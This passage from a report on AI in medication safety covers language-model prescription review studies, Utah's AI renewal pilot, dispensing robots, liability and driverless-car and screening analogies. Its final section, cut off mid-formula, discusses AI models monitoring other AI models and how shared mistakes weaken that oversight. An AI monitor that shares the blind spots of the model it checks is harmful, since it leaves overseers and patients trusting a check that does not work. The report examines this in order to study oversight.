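The software caught all 120 orders that needed intervention, but it flagged 28% of all orders, and more than three-quarters of the alerts required no action. By the 3/n rule, no misses in 120 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2.5%. Each test lasted one to five days. The model learned from pharmacists' past interventions, and pharmacists also decided which orders counted as errors, so the study could not reveal mistakes that pharmacists habitually overlook.

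### Language models that read the order

A hospital can give a language model the order and the patient's details as text, with instructions to look for problems. The model then lists its objections and the reasons for them. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, added an earlier step at a hospital in Shanghai. Their software uses each drug's code to find the official package insert, then copies the approved uses, doses, warnings and interactions into the model's instructions. Adding the inserts reduced the number of prescriptions about which the model made false statements, such as inventing interactions, from 42 to 10 out of 213.

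To catch the order for 38½ tablets, a language model would need the converted dose and the boy's list of home medicines, which would show that he normally took one tablet twice a day. It could then flag that nothing in the record explained the change. If the record also included the pharmacist's request for a 160 mg dose, the model might infer that the doctor had used the wrong unit. A warning that specific would be harder to dismiss than a standard dose alert, although a busy pharmacist might not read it either.

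*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system with a narrower job. Its language model, trained on 1,000 directions that experts at Amazon Pharmacy had annotated, picks out the essential parts of a prescription, such as the dose and frequency, and assembles them into instructions for the patient. This helps prevent mistakes in transferring the prescription to the label. But the model would copy an order for 38½ tablets too, so it would also need a check on the dose.

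### Pharmacists alone, AI alone and both together

Two studies compared all three arrangements on the same kind of task. In the first, *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 complicated cases from 16 medical specialties. The cases contained 91 errors, adapted from ones that pharmacists in Singapore had reported. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with advice from the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To get credit for an error, they had to identify the problem and propose an acceptable remedy.

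In the second study, Liu and colleagues used 213 real outpatient prescriptions. Two pharmacists with one to two years' experience each reviewed half of them alone and the other half with the AI's advice. Senior pharmacists judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

| Result | Pharmacist alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues: errors identified | 46% | 51% | 61% |
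| Ong and colleagues: errors that could cause serious harm | about 44% | 52% | 66% |
| Liu and colleagues: bad prescriptions caught, of 62 | 34 | 62 | 61 |
| Liu and colleagues: good prescriptions wrongly flagged, of 151 | 9 | 15 | 5 |

The overall differences in Ong and colleagues' study could be due to chance (p = 0.38), which isn't surprising with only six pharmacists. The pharmacists identified less than half the errors, even though they had about 12 minutes per case, far longer than a busy hospital allows.

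The Shanghai result is much clearer. The AI flagged all 62 bad prescriptions, so the pharmacists working alone caught none that it had missed, which does not support the common assumption that a person always catches some errors the machine doesn't. When they worked with the AI, the pharmacists helped by dismissing 10 of its 15 false alarms, but they accepted the other five and wrongly dismissed one real error. They also took 1.12 minutes per prescription with the AI, compared with 2.33 when working alone.

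The senior pharmacists also made mistakes. When they rechecked prescriptions that they had passed but someone else in the experiment had flagged, they decided that three were inappropriate.

The types of error limit what the Shanghai study can show:

| Type of error | Number | Missed by pharmacist alone | Missed by both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis | 51 | 20 | 1 |
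| Wrong dose | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Duplicate treatment | 5 | 4 | 0 |

No prescription in the sample had a clinically important interaction or a drug that the patient's condition ruled out. The AI had no data on allergies, kidney function or earlier medicines. More experienced pharmacists would probably have missed fewer errors.

The two studies had different results for doses. In Singapore, pharmacists identified 52% of dosing errors on their own and 43% with the AI, the only category in which its advice seemed to make them worse. That model relied on its training, and Ong and colleagues point out that recommended doses vary between regions and hospitals. The Shanghai model was given the package inserts, and the study judged doses against those same inserts, so the model could look up the correct answers.

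Without that help, chatbots do much worse. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) tested five chatbots on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition. The prescriptions contained 270 problems. The best chatbot found 70% of them and the worst found 45%. The worst was GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old by then.

| Type of problem | Number | Worst to best chatbot |
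|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or directions | 94 | 45% to 79% |
| Drug ruled out by the patient's condition | 44 | 52% to 82% |
| Drug did not suit the diagnosis | 41 | 17% to 59% |
| Harmful combination | 33 | 30% to 73% |
| Duplicate treatment | 12 | 50% to 75% |

No chatbot was best at everything. Qwen caught the most drug interactions but the fewest drugs that did not suit the diagnosis. Chatbots got credit in this test only if they gave the right reason, whereas Liu and colleagues gave their AI credit for flagging a bad prescription.

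### Knowing that something is wrong

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, ran a language model on the real records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model flagged all 206 patients whom an experienced clinician judged to have a medication problem, and 12 of the 71 judged to have none. But its output was completely right, including what to do about the problem, for only 130 patients (46.9%).

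Only 14% of the model's failures were factual errors, such as claiming that a heart drug contained an opioid. Most came from misjudging the patient's circumstances. One woman had two strengths of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, because no single tablet gave her 3.75 mg dose. The model flagged this as a duplication and advised stopping one. It also recommended restarting four heart medicines for a frail 80-year-old who had stopped them nine months earlier, and recommended that another patient immediately stop a drug she needed to reduce gradually.

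A pharmacist who uses the model to flag possible problems can correct such advice, but a system that changed orders by itself would turn it into new order errors. The clinician judged that following the advice would have caused no harm or mild harm in 92% of the failures, and could have caused severe harm in one case.

The perfect detection rate is probably too high, because the clinician saw the model's answers during the review and may have missed the same problems it did. The model was also inconsistent. When the researchers reran it on patients it had not flagged, it flagged them 37% of the time.

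Better models should reduce some of these mistakes, and most of the models in these studies are well behind the best ones now available. *RxEval* (2026), which tested how well models choose medicines, included the more recent GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some cases, both still ignored a recorded allergy or a current medicine, or failed to recognise kidney problems from laboratory results. These examples do not show how often such mistakes happen, but they do show that a model may not use the right information even when it is in the record.

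### Cameras that identify tablets and vials

Image recognition, such as the tablet-checking AI that Kim and colleagues studied, checks the product instead of the order. Suppose 1.5% of bottles contain the wrong drug, and a system correctly classifies 98% of those bottles and 98% of the rest. In 10,000 bottles, it would catch 147 of the 150 with the wrong drug and also reject 197 with the right one. More than half its warnings would be false, although a pharmacist can check each one quickly by looking at the tablets.

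A camera examines the tablets themselves, so it is most useful where a barcode can't help, such as when someone has loaded the wrong tablets into a robot.

Cameras could also monitor people as they prepare or give medicines. The systems that Hêche and colleagues reviewed first find the medicine or a hand movement in the video, then check for an error. Some recognised more than 95% of the target events, but mostly in controlled settings. In principle, a camera system that could read vial labels would have warned the nurse at Vanderbilt that she was holding vecuronium.

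A camera would not have stopped the 38½ tablets, because they matched the order.

### Utah's trial of automatic renewals

Since January 2026, Utah has let residents ask an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic to renew a prescription that a doctor has already given them, which goes further than checking orders. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the programme covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. In the first phase, physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients, and the system passes some cases to a person automatically.

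Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Without physician review, about one in 11 of the AI's renewals would have gone against a physician's judgement, though some of those disagreements may have been trivial.

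The physicians worked for Doctronic and knew what the AI had recommended, both of which could have raised agreement. The state has begun an independent review. The sample is also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of 250 patients was harmed, the true rate could be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%.

A renewal is easier to judge than a new hospital order because the patient has already taken the drug. The main question is whether anything has changed, such as the patient's kidney function or other medicines, and the AI may lack the information to answer it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether the state should require access to the patient's health record from an ordinary clinic.

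Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July and that the company expected to switch to full automation soon. In March, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for the programme to stop because of the risk of automatically renewing drugs with side effects or interactions. The board's head said they had learned of it from the news. None of the five AI experts who oversee the programme is a doctor. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) adds that the US Food and Drug Administration had signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

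### Artificial tests and too many alerts

Critics of these systems have good reason to distrust test scores. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, gave 18 language models and 27 pharmacists questions from pharmacists' training textbooks. On questions with one right answer, the best model scored 94% and the most senior pharmacists 90%. On questions with several right answers, the best model scored 80% and no group of pharmacists reached 24%. Those low scores probably understate how well hospital pharmacists do their jobs, since they took the test without reference books. Textbook questions also contain all the facts needed to answer them, unlike many hospital records.

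A language model that does well on invented cases can do much worse with real patients. *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety* reports that GPT-5 identified 95% of the important drug interactions in 40 invented surgical cases. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, gave it the medicines of 101 real intensive care patients and asked for serious interactions only. It listed 726, about seven per patient. A standard rule-based checker rated 80 of these as serious and 297 as milder, and found no interaction for the other 349. GPT-5 also missed 25 interactions that the checker rated as serious.

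The checker could be wrong about some of the 349. The paper's per-patient figures are also unreliable, because it reports a median of zero interactions per patient from the checker but also reports that 84 of the 101 patients had a serious one. Still, a doctor who received seven serious warnings per patient would soon stop reading them.

False alarms also become more of a problem when errors are rare. If p is the share of prescriptions with an error, then

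share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Sensitivity is the share of bad prescriptions that the software flags, and specificity is the share of good ones that it leaves alone. The AI in Shanghai had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90.1%. With the same accuracy, its alerts would be right this often elsewhere:

| Prescriptions with an error | Alerts that are right |
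|---|---|
| 29.1%, as in Shanghai | 81% |
| 8.8%, as in EQUIP | 49% |
| 1.1%, as in the Korean orders used for training | 10% |

Even so, this could improve on existing software. At EQUIP's error rate, a pharmacist who reviewed 300 orders in a shift would see about 53 alerts, roughly half of them correct. The pharmacist in San Francisco got warnings for about half of all orders. Jeong and colleagues also send alerts to pharmacists, who dismiss the irrelevant ones before anyone interrupts a doctor. But Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may pay less attention to orders the AI has not flagged.

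Some evidence also comes from ordinary care. Normand and colleagues describe a trial by Korom and colleagues that covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where a language model checked some clinicians' work. Clinicians with the model made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, and the researchers detected no case in which its advice caused harm. The two groups' patients did not differ significantly in how they said they were doing shortly afterwards.

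The trial tested advice that clinicians could ignore, so it provides little evidence about letting software approve orders alone. Other published evidence on that is also thin. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools* reviewed 1,733 papers on AI in pharmacy and found that 265 discussed possible harm to patients, but none of these reported an actual injury. Injuries may be rare, or few researchers may have looked for them.

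## Dividing checks and responsibility between pharmacists and machines

A hospital with a dispensing robot has to decide what its pharmacists should still check. They can check every item, check only some, or leave accuracy to the machine and spend the time saved on clinical review. Some companies want to go further and run a pharmacy with no pharmacist present. For most hospitals, the best choice is probably to check the riskiest items for accuracy and do more clinical review, but that works only if managers don't cut pharmacists' jobs.

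### Which items a person should check

Suppose a pharmacy with a robot supplies 100,000 items, of which 50 contain a filling error, close to Kobe's rate after its robots arrived. Assume an accuracy check takes 15 seconds and catches 80% of errors, about the share pharmacists caught in Cina's study.

| Items that a person checks | Hours of checking | Filling errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| All | 417 | 40 |
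| A random 10% | 42 | 4 |
| The 17% that include hand-picked medicines | 71 | 34 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The proportions in the third row come from Madrid, where such prescriptions accounted for 16 of the 19 errors that remained with the robot in use. If other pharmacies are similar, checking only those prescriptions would catch most of the errors with about a sixth of the work.

Checking everything takes about ten hours of work for each error caught, and perhaps more, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But it also covers unexpected mistakes. In Kobe, the two errors that left the pharmacy after the robots arrived were of miscellaneous kinds, such as a wrong label on a bag, which a check limited to items picked by hand could miss.

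A random sample is a poor way to catch isolated errors, but it is much better at revealing a loading mistake, which affects many prescriptions. If a person checks a share s of items and catches a share c of the errors in them, the chance of catching at least one of n wrong prescriptions is

1 − (1 − s × c)ⁿ

If the wrong tablets go into 33 prescriptions, checking a 10% sample has a 94% chance of catching at least one, although several patients may already have received the wrong tablets by then. For 16 prescriptions, the chance is 74%. Both figures are too high if the wrong tablets look like the right ones, because a checker who misses the first error may miss the rest.

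Checking only the first container filled after each refill would be quicker. A 500-tablet bottle fills about 16 prescriptions, so this means checking roughly one in 16. This check could still miss an error like the trazodone one, where an employee poured in one correct bottle and one wrong one, because the first container might hold only the correct tablets.

Dropping the accuracy check would give the hospital 417 hours for clinical review. Pharmacists in Shanghai took 2.33 minutes per prescription without AI, and at that speed the hospital's pharmacists could review about 10,700 more prescriptions. The EQUIP study found one serious or potentially lethal error in about 150 orders, so the extra reviews would stop about 70 such errors. The accuracy check would have caught 40 filling errors, perhaps three of them serious, judging by the severity of the errors that pharmacists missed in Cina's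 study.

The comparison favours clinical review less if pharmacists already review every order, because a second review can find only what the first one missed. But there are probably still many improper orders to find, since many American hospitals let software approve some orders without a pharmacist, and the Chinese intravenous centre found four times as many improper orders when its pharmacists checked more intensively.

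### Where the saved time goes

Much of the time that dispensing robots save belongs to staff other than pharmacists, although hospitals often justify the robots as a way to free pharmacists for more valuable work. Hospital Pharmacy Europe's *Assessing the impact of automated dispensing* describes a study in which a machine packed single doses for ward carts. Technicians spent 124 fewer minutes filling the carts, on average, but pharmacists spent only 25 fewer minutes checking them, a reduction that could be due to chance. The machine produced the doses in a strip, which the pharmacists had to cut up.

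At a 600-bed British teaching hospital in the same review, a pack-picking robot raised output by 43%, from 9.2 to 13.2 items per person per hour. At that rate, the same workload would need about 30% fewer staff hours. Managers could use those hours for patient care or a growing number of prescriptions, or cut them to save money.

Ward cabinets freed pharmacists more directly on one American ward, where the share of time they spent sorting out supply problems fell from 25% to less than 5%. On a London surgical ward, however, pharmacists' visits grew from 68 minutes to 98 after the hospital installed electronic prescribing and an automated cabinet. Previously, 22% of the paper charts had been unavailable when the pharmacist came, but now all of them could be read on a screen. Reading the additional charts took time, but was probably good for patients.

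There is less evidence about what happened to the jobs. Beard and Smith report that linking prescribing to the robots freed four inpatient dispensary staff for redeployment, so that hospital, at least, did not simply cut the jobs. *Robots automate behind-the-scenes pharmacy work, ease pharmacists' burden* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a three-armed robot in Beijing that mixes intravenous drugs and is promoted for cutting staffing needs by more than 80%. A pharmacist there still loads the vials and handles complex mixtures and unusual doses.

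These examples show that buying a robot does not by itself put a pharmacist on a ward, though they are too few to show what hospitals usually do. If most of the saved hours are technicians' hours, the hospital has to retrain people or replace technician posts with pharmacist posts. It could also free pharmacists without a robot by letting technicians do the accuracy check, which they did almost as well as pharmacists in the syringe trial.

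### What pharmacists achieve on the wards

The classic evidence for moving pharmacists to the wards is *Pharmacist Participation on Physician Rounds and Adverse Drug Events in the Intensive Care Unit* (Leape, Cullen and colleagues, 1999). A senior pharmacist joined the doctors' morning rounds in an intensive care unit in Boston, stayed for the rest of the morning to answer questions and was on call for the rest of the day. Preventable injuries from ordering errors fell from 10.4 to 3.5 per 1,000 patient-days. In a comparison unit without the pharmacist, they rose from 10.9 to 12.4.

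The doctors accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations. On rounds, the pharmacist could hear why the doctor wanted a drug and could object before anyone entered the order. In the earlier Boston research, pharmacists working mostly from the pharmacy often lacked this information.

The study had only 75 patients in each group, and the comparison unit treated heart patients, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Pharmacist Participation in Multidisciplinary Critical Care Teams* (Lee, Ryu and colleagues, 2019) combined 14 earlier and later studies. With a pharmacist on the team, the odds of a preventable drug injury were 74% lower and the odds of death 22% lower. Hospitals that add pharmacists may improve care in other ways at the same time, so the figure for deaths in particular may be too high. The result for injuries is more believable because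 the pharmacist was there to prevent them.

An hour of a pharmacist's time probably prevents less harm on an ordinary ward than in intensive care, where patients take many dangerous drugs. But checking a robot's packs prevents so little harm that an hour on the ward is still likely to prevent more.

### Safeguards that do not depend on vigilance

A hospital can also change the machines so that it relies less on people to notice dangerous errors. For example, the software could reject any order whose converted dose is above a fixed limit, which would have stopped the order for 38½ tablets.

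The best test of blocking is *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom and colleagues, 2010). It randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to ordinary practice or to a system that almost completely blocked orders combining the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Septra). Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of the blocks, compared with 13.5% of alerts in the other group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

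A hard limit therefore suits doses that almost no patient should receive, such as a gram of lorazepam. For doses that are merely unusual, the software could hold the order until a pharmacist has spoken to the doctor. In the digoxin case, hospital policy already required that call, but the computer let the pharmacist continue without making it.

A robot could also stop when a single dose needs too many tablets. It already has the count because it must collect that many packets. The limit would have to vary by drug, since a patient may properly take 12 small tablets of the steroid prednisolone at once. The rule would stop an order for 38½ antibiotic tablets or a thousand lorazepam tablets, but not the order for 984 units of insulin, which fits in one vial. Cabinets would need to share their counts, because the nurse in the phenytoin case collected her 32 vials from three cabinets. The evidence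 for this rule comes from cases like these, not trials, but the rule would cost little and interrupt few people.

The evidence for scanning every container is stronger. Poon, Cina and colleagues (2006), in *Medication Dispensing Errors and Potential Adverse Drug Events before and after Implementing Bar Code Technology in the Pharmacy*, compared three ways of using scanners in one hospital pharmacy. The table shows the change in the errors that scanning was meant to prevent.

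| Scanning rule | All targeted errors | Potential adverse drug events |
|---|---|---|
| Scan every dose (two versions) | down 93% to 96% | down 86% to 97% |
| Not every dose scanned | down 60% | up 2.4-fold |

The shortcut reduced the total number of errors but increased the risk of harm. Poon and colleagues studied doses leaving a pharmacy rather than bottles going into a robot, but the trazodone case involved the same weakness, because staff relied on one correct scan to verify items that nobody had scanned. A robot that keeps a cell closed until someone has scanned each bottle prevents that shortcut, although a person can still scan one bottle and pour from another.

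A hospital can plant test errors in the checks that people still do, much as airports add images of weapons to luggage scans. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. Pharmacists might not benefit as much, but the hospital could also use planted errors to measure how well the check works. If pharmacists caught 80 of 100, the true catch rate would probably be between about 72% and 88%. Staff would have to track each planted error so that none reached a patient.

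### Who answers for a machine's error

Nobody can sue a robot or strike it off a professional register, so a person or an organisation has to answer for its mistakes. The General Pharmaceutical Council says pharmacy professionals remain personally accountable for their decisions when they use AI, according to Pharmacy Business' *Pharmacists should use professional judgement while using AI*. The Pharmacists' Defence Association (PDA, 2026), which represents pharmacists, agrees. In its guidance, it calls its approach "professional in the loop" and tells pharmacists to actively oversee anything that AI influences.

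The PDA also thinks this could be unfair to pharmacists. Bone (2026) reports in *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association* that in October the PDA's director of professional development, Mark DasGupta, warned that pharmacists could become "liability sinks" while AI regulation is in its infancy. The term compares a clinician to a heat sink, the part of a machine that absorbs unwanted heat. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* argues that clinicians may end up only quickly checking whether AI advice makes sense, while carrying the legal blame for recommendations they could neither understand nor control.

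Something like this can happen without AI. In 2022, a jury convicted the Vanderbilt nurse of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and she received three years' probation. Her mistakes were serious, but the cabinet's design and the hospital's lack of precautions also contributed to the patient's death.

An NHS hospital patient who seeks compensation normally claims against the hospital, not the pharmacist. NHS Resolution, which handles these claims, has published guidance on how its schemes apply to AI. A hospital pharmacist faces a greater risk from the professional regulator than from a compensation claim. Keystone Law's *What are the risks of using AI in pharmacy* warns that AI-related errors could lead to investigations of a pharmacist's fitness to practise.

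Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the medicines regulator had set up a year earlier, recommended in its report of 10 September 2026 that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct responsibilities. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a contract between a manufacturer and a hospital should set out which risks each will control, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The Commission also wants the health department to ensure that patients can get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.

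MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) proposes approving new AI models in stages, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A model would work under close supervision until it had proved safe in practice. Regulators would keep monitoring it afterwards and have stronger powers to act. The Commission noted that many makers register their own AI products in the lowest risk class, and that some of these products may need outside scrutiny before use.

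The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). That does not settle who pays when software causes an injury. Medical Protection, which defends doctors, welcomed the Commission's view that professionals should not be held responsible for risks they cannot realistically manage, but was disappointed that it did not specifically recommend updating product liability law. Without that change, a hospital and a software company may still have to argue in court over who is to blame.

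There is still a good case for keeping a named professional responsible. A patient needs to know whom to ask about an unusual dose, and a nurse needs someone with the authority to stop it. A pharmacist who must explain a decision also has more reason to call the doctor. When responsibility is shared among a supplier, a hospital and several departments, each can assume that another has checked.

But making someone responsible for a check does not give them the time or information to do it, as the San Francisco overdose showed. Each party should therefore answer for what it controls. A pharmacist should answer for dismissing a clear warning without calling the doctor. Managers should answer for a system that shows 150 warnings a shift, or for dropping a check without measuring what it caught. The manufacturer should answer for a cabinet that opens the wrong drawer.

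### Queue's pharmacy without staff

Queue, a Californian company, announced a machine on 30 June 2026 that it calls the first fully autonomous pharmacy. According to PYMNTS's *First Fully Robotic Pharmacy Fills a Prescription in Under 60 Seconds* (2026), the machine takes in sealed wholesale bottles and produces filled, verified containers with no human involvement in dispensing. It covers 250 common medicines, or about 280 according to SiliconANGLE's *Queue raises $12.6M to launch ‘fully robotic pharmacy’ kiosk* (2026). Queue says the machine can cut the cost of filling prescriptions by up to 96%. Fierce Healthcare's *Startup Queue lands $12.6M to launch autonomous robotic pharmacy kiosks* reports that the company sees hospitals as one possible location.

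InternetUA's *Фармацевти більше не потрібні* (2026) reports on a dispensing machine from the company Queue. The patient shows a code on a phone, a camera scans every tablet and compares it with the drug's official code, and the machine calls a technician only for restocking. If the camera works as Queue describes, it could reveal that someone had loaded the wrong bottle. These are the company's claims, however, and a low cost per prescription does not show that the error rate is low.

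The camera cannot catch errors in the order. InternetUA reports that specialists worry about losing the pharmacist who would notice a dangerous drug combination, and want Queue to provide a live remote link to a pharmacist.

American law already requires much of this. The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 requires states to provide for a review of each Medicaid prescription before the patient receives it. The review covers problems such as interactions, allergies and wrong doses, and a pharmacist must also offer to discuss the medicine. States set most of the other rules. A California law passed in 2018 allows machines to dispense directly to patients, but only after a pharmacist has reviewed the prescription and the patient's profile. The first time a patient gets a drug this way, a pharmacist must also talk to them over two-way video.

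If California treats Queue's kiosk as one of these machines, the pharmacist can work away from the counter but must still review prescriptions. At under a minute each, the kiosk could fill 60 prescriptions an hour, whereas a pharmacist working at the Shanghai pace would review about 26. With AI advice, the Shanghai pharmacists could have reviewed about 54. A company that wants to keep its machine busy therefore has a strong reason to give its pharmacists AI, and later to ask regulators whether pharmacists are still required.

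## The same trade-off in driving, cancer screening and AI oversight

In driving, cancer screening and AI oversight, as in pharmacies, a machine that makes fewer errors may replace a person who makes different ones. Driverless cars crash far less often than human drivers, but some have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Swedish researchers have tested AI in breast screening with a stronger study design than the before-and-after comparisons used for dispensing robots. Companies also use AI models to check other AI models, but this works badly if both make the same mistakes.

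### Driverless cars and school buses

By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in several American cities without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. In that comparison, its taxis had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about three instead of 58) and 82% fewer with any reported injury (about 180 instead of 1,020).

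The reduction varied widely by type of crash:

| Crashes with a reported injury | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total, compared with about a sixth of the total expected for human drivers. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so in many of these another driver may have hit the Waymo car from behind, perhaps because it braked unexpectedly.

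An independent study also favours the cars, though by less. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, found a 68% lower crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles. The two analyses differ most in San Francisco, where the institute found a crash rate only 35% lower, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The institute counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police, and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. That benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers, so the comparison does not show how the cars would do against careful, sober ones.

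In driving, a filling error corresponds to poor execution, such as braking too late. An order error corresponds to a bad plan that the car carries out well, such as moving off smoothly past a school bus that is flashing its red lights, when American drivers are required to stop.

Waymo explained how this happened in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars in November and announced a recall in December.

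The update may not have worked. The Austin school district, in a letter published by NHTSA, listed 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed its school buses, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that the updates were in place. In one, a student was still in the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said its fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the fix had failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car.

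Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and far more often in total. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* attributes 24 of more than 7,000 violations since the start of the school year to Waymo cars. That is about 0.3%. If Waymo's cars made up less than 0.3% of the traffic meeting school buses, they broke this law at a higher rate than the average driver, but nobody has published that share.

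With no driver, the remaining human check is a remote assistant whom the car can consult. This check introduced an error in Austin on 12 January 2026, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children, and was the first vehicle to do so. Its software asked an assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

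Crash counts are stronger evidence for the cars than filling-error counts are for dispensing machines, because they include harm from bad plans as well as bad driving, while filling-error counts leave out errors in the orders. The school-bus fault would have had to cause about 55 serious crashes to cancel the benefit in Waymo's figures. The crash total is therefore good evidence that replacing average drivers with these cars prevents injuries.

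It is much weaker evidence that the school-bus fault is harmless. Even with no collisions in 12 passings, the chance of a collision on each passing could be as high as one in five. A regulator that looked only at the crash total would also have missed the fault, because the total could stay low until a car hit a child.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In traditional Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, a breast X-ray. In the MASAI trial, AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains. A radiologist still read every image, but the AI replaced many second readings.

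A radiologist who overlooks a visible tumour makes something like a filling error, because the reading does not match the image. A cancer that the mammogram does not show is the nearest equivalent of an order error, because even a perfect reading would miss it. The second radiologist is the human check. The main difference from dispensing is that a pharmacist can compare a box with an order immediately, whereas nobody knows for certain on the day of screening which women have cancer.

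The researchers therefore counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two arrangements.

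| Result | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rates that HealthDay (2026) reports amount to about 93 women in one group and 82 in the other. A difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. But the researchers set out to show that the AI-supported arrangement was not meaningfully worse, and they succeeded.

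The increase in the share of cancers found is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031, according to epocrates), but it is harder to interpret, because screening finds some cancers that would never have made the woman ill. Finding more of those raises the percentage without helping anyone. The interval cancer rate does not have this problem. According to the press release ecancer published, women in the AI group were also less likely to be diagnosed with an aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years, so the extra cancers the AI helped to find probably included some dangerous ones. Earlier results from the trial, summarised in ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed 44% less reading work for radiologists.

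Unlike the dispensing studies, this design assigns groups at random and compares them over the same period. New staff, a pandemic or another piece of software would therefore affect both groups alike, whereas in Taichung and Valenciennes such changes coincided with the arrival of the machines.

Just as importantly, the trial counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed whether or not anyone at the screening suspected them. It therefore included cancers that the radiologists and the AI both missed, and any that a radiologist missed because of automation bias. By contrast, most of the dispensing studies left out any error that the staff overlooked.

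MASAI does not show whether the AI's scores or its marks on the images helped more. The trial supports replacing many second readers with AI, but it did not test replacing the first reader, because it had no group in which AI read mammograms alone.

### AI models that check other AI models

When a person asks an AI model to write a program, a bug that makes the program do something other than what they asked for is equivalent to a filling error. A bad instruction, such as one to delete records that a company must keep by law, is equivalent to an order error. As the human check, a person reviews the program before anyone runs it. Models now produce more work than people can read, so companies often give the review to another model.

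A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the one it is checking. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. The researchers therefore compared the agreement they observed with the agreement they would expect from the models' accuracy alone:

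similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

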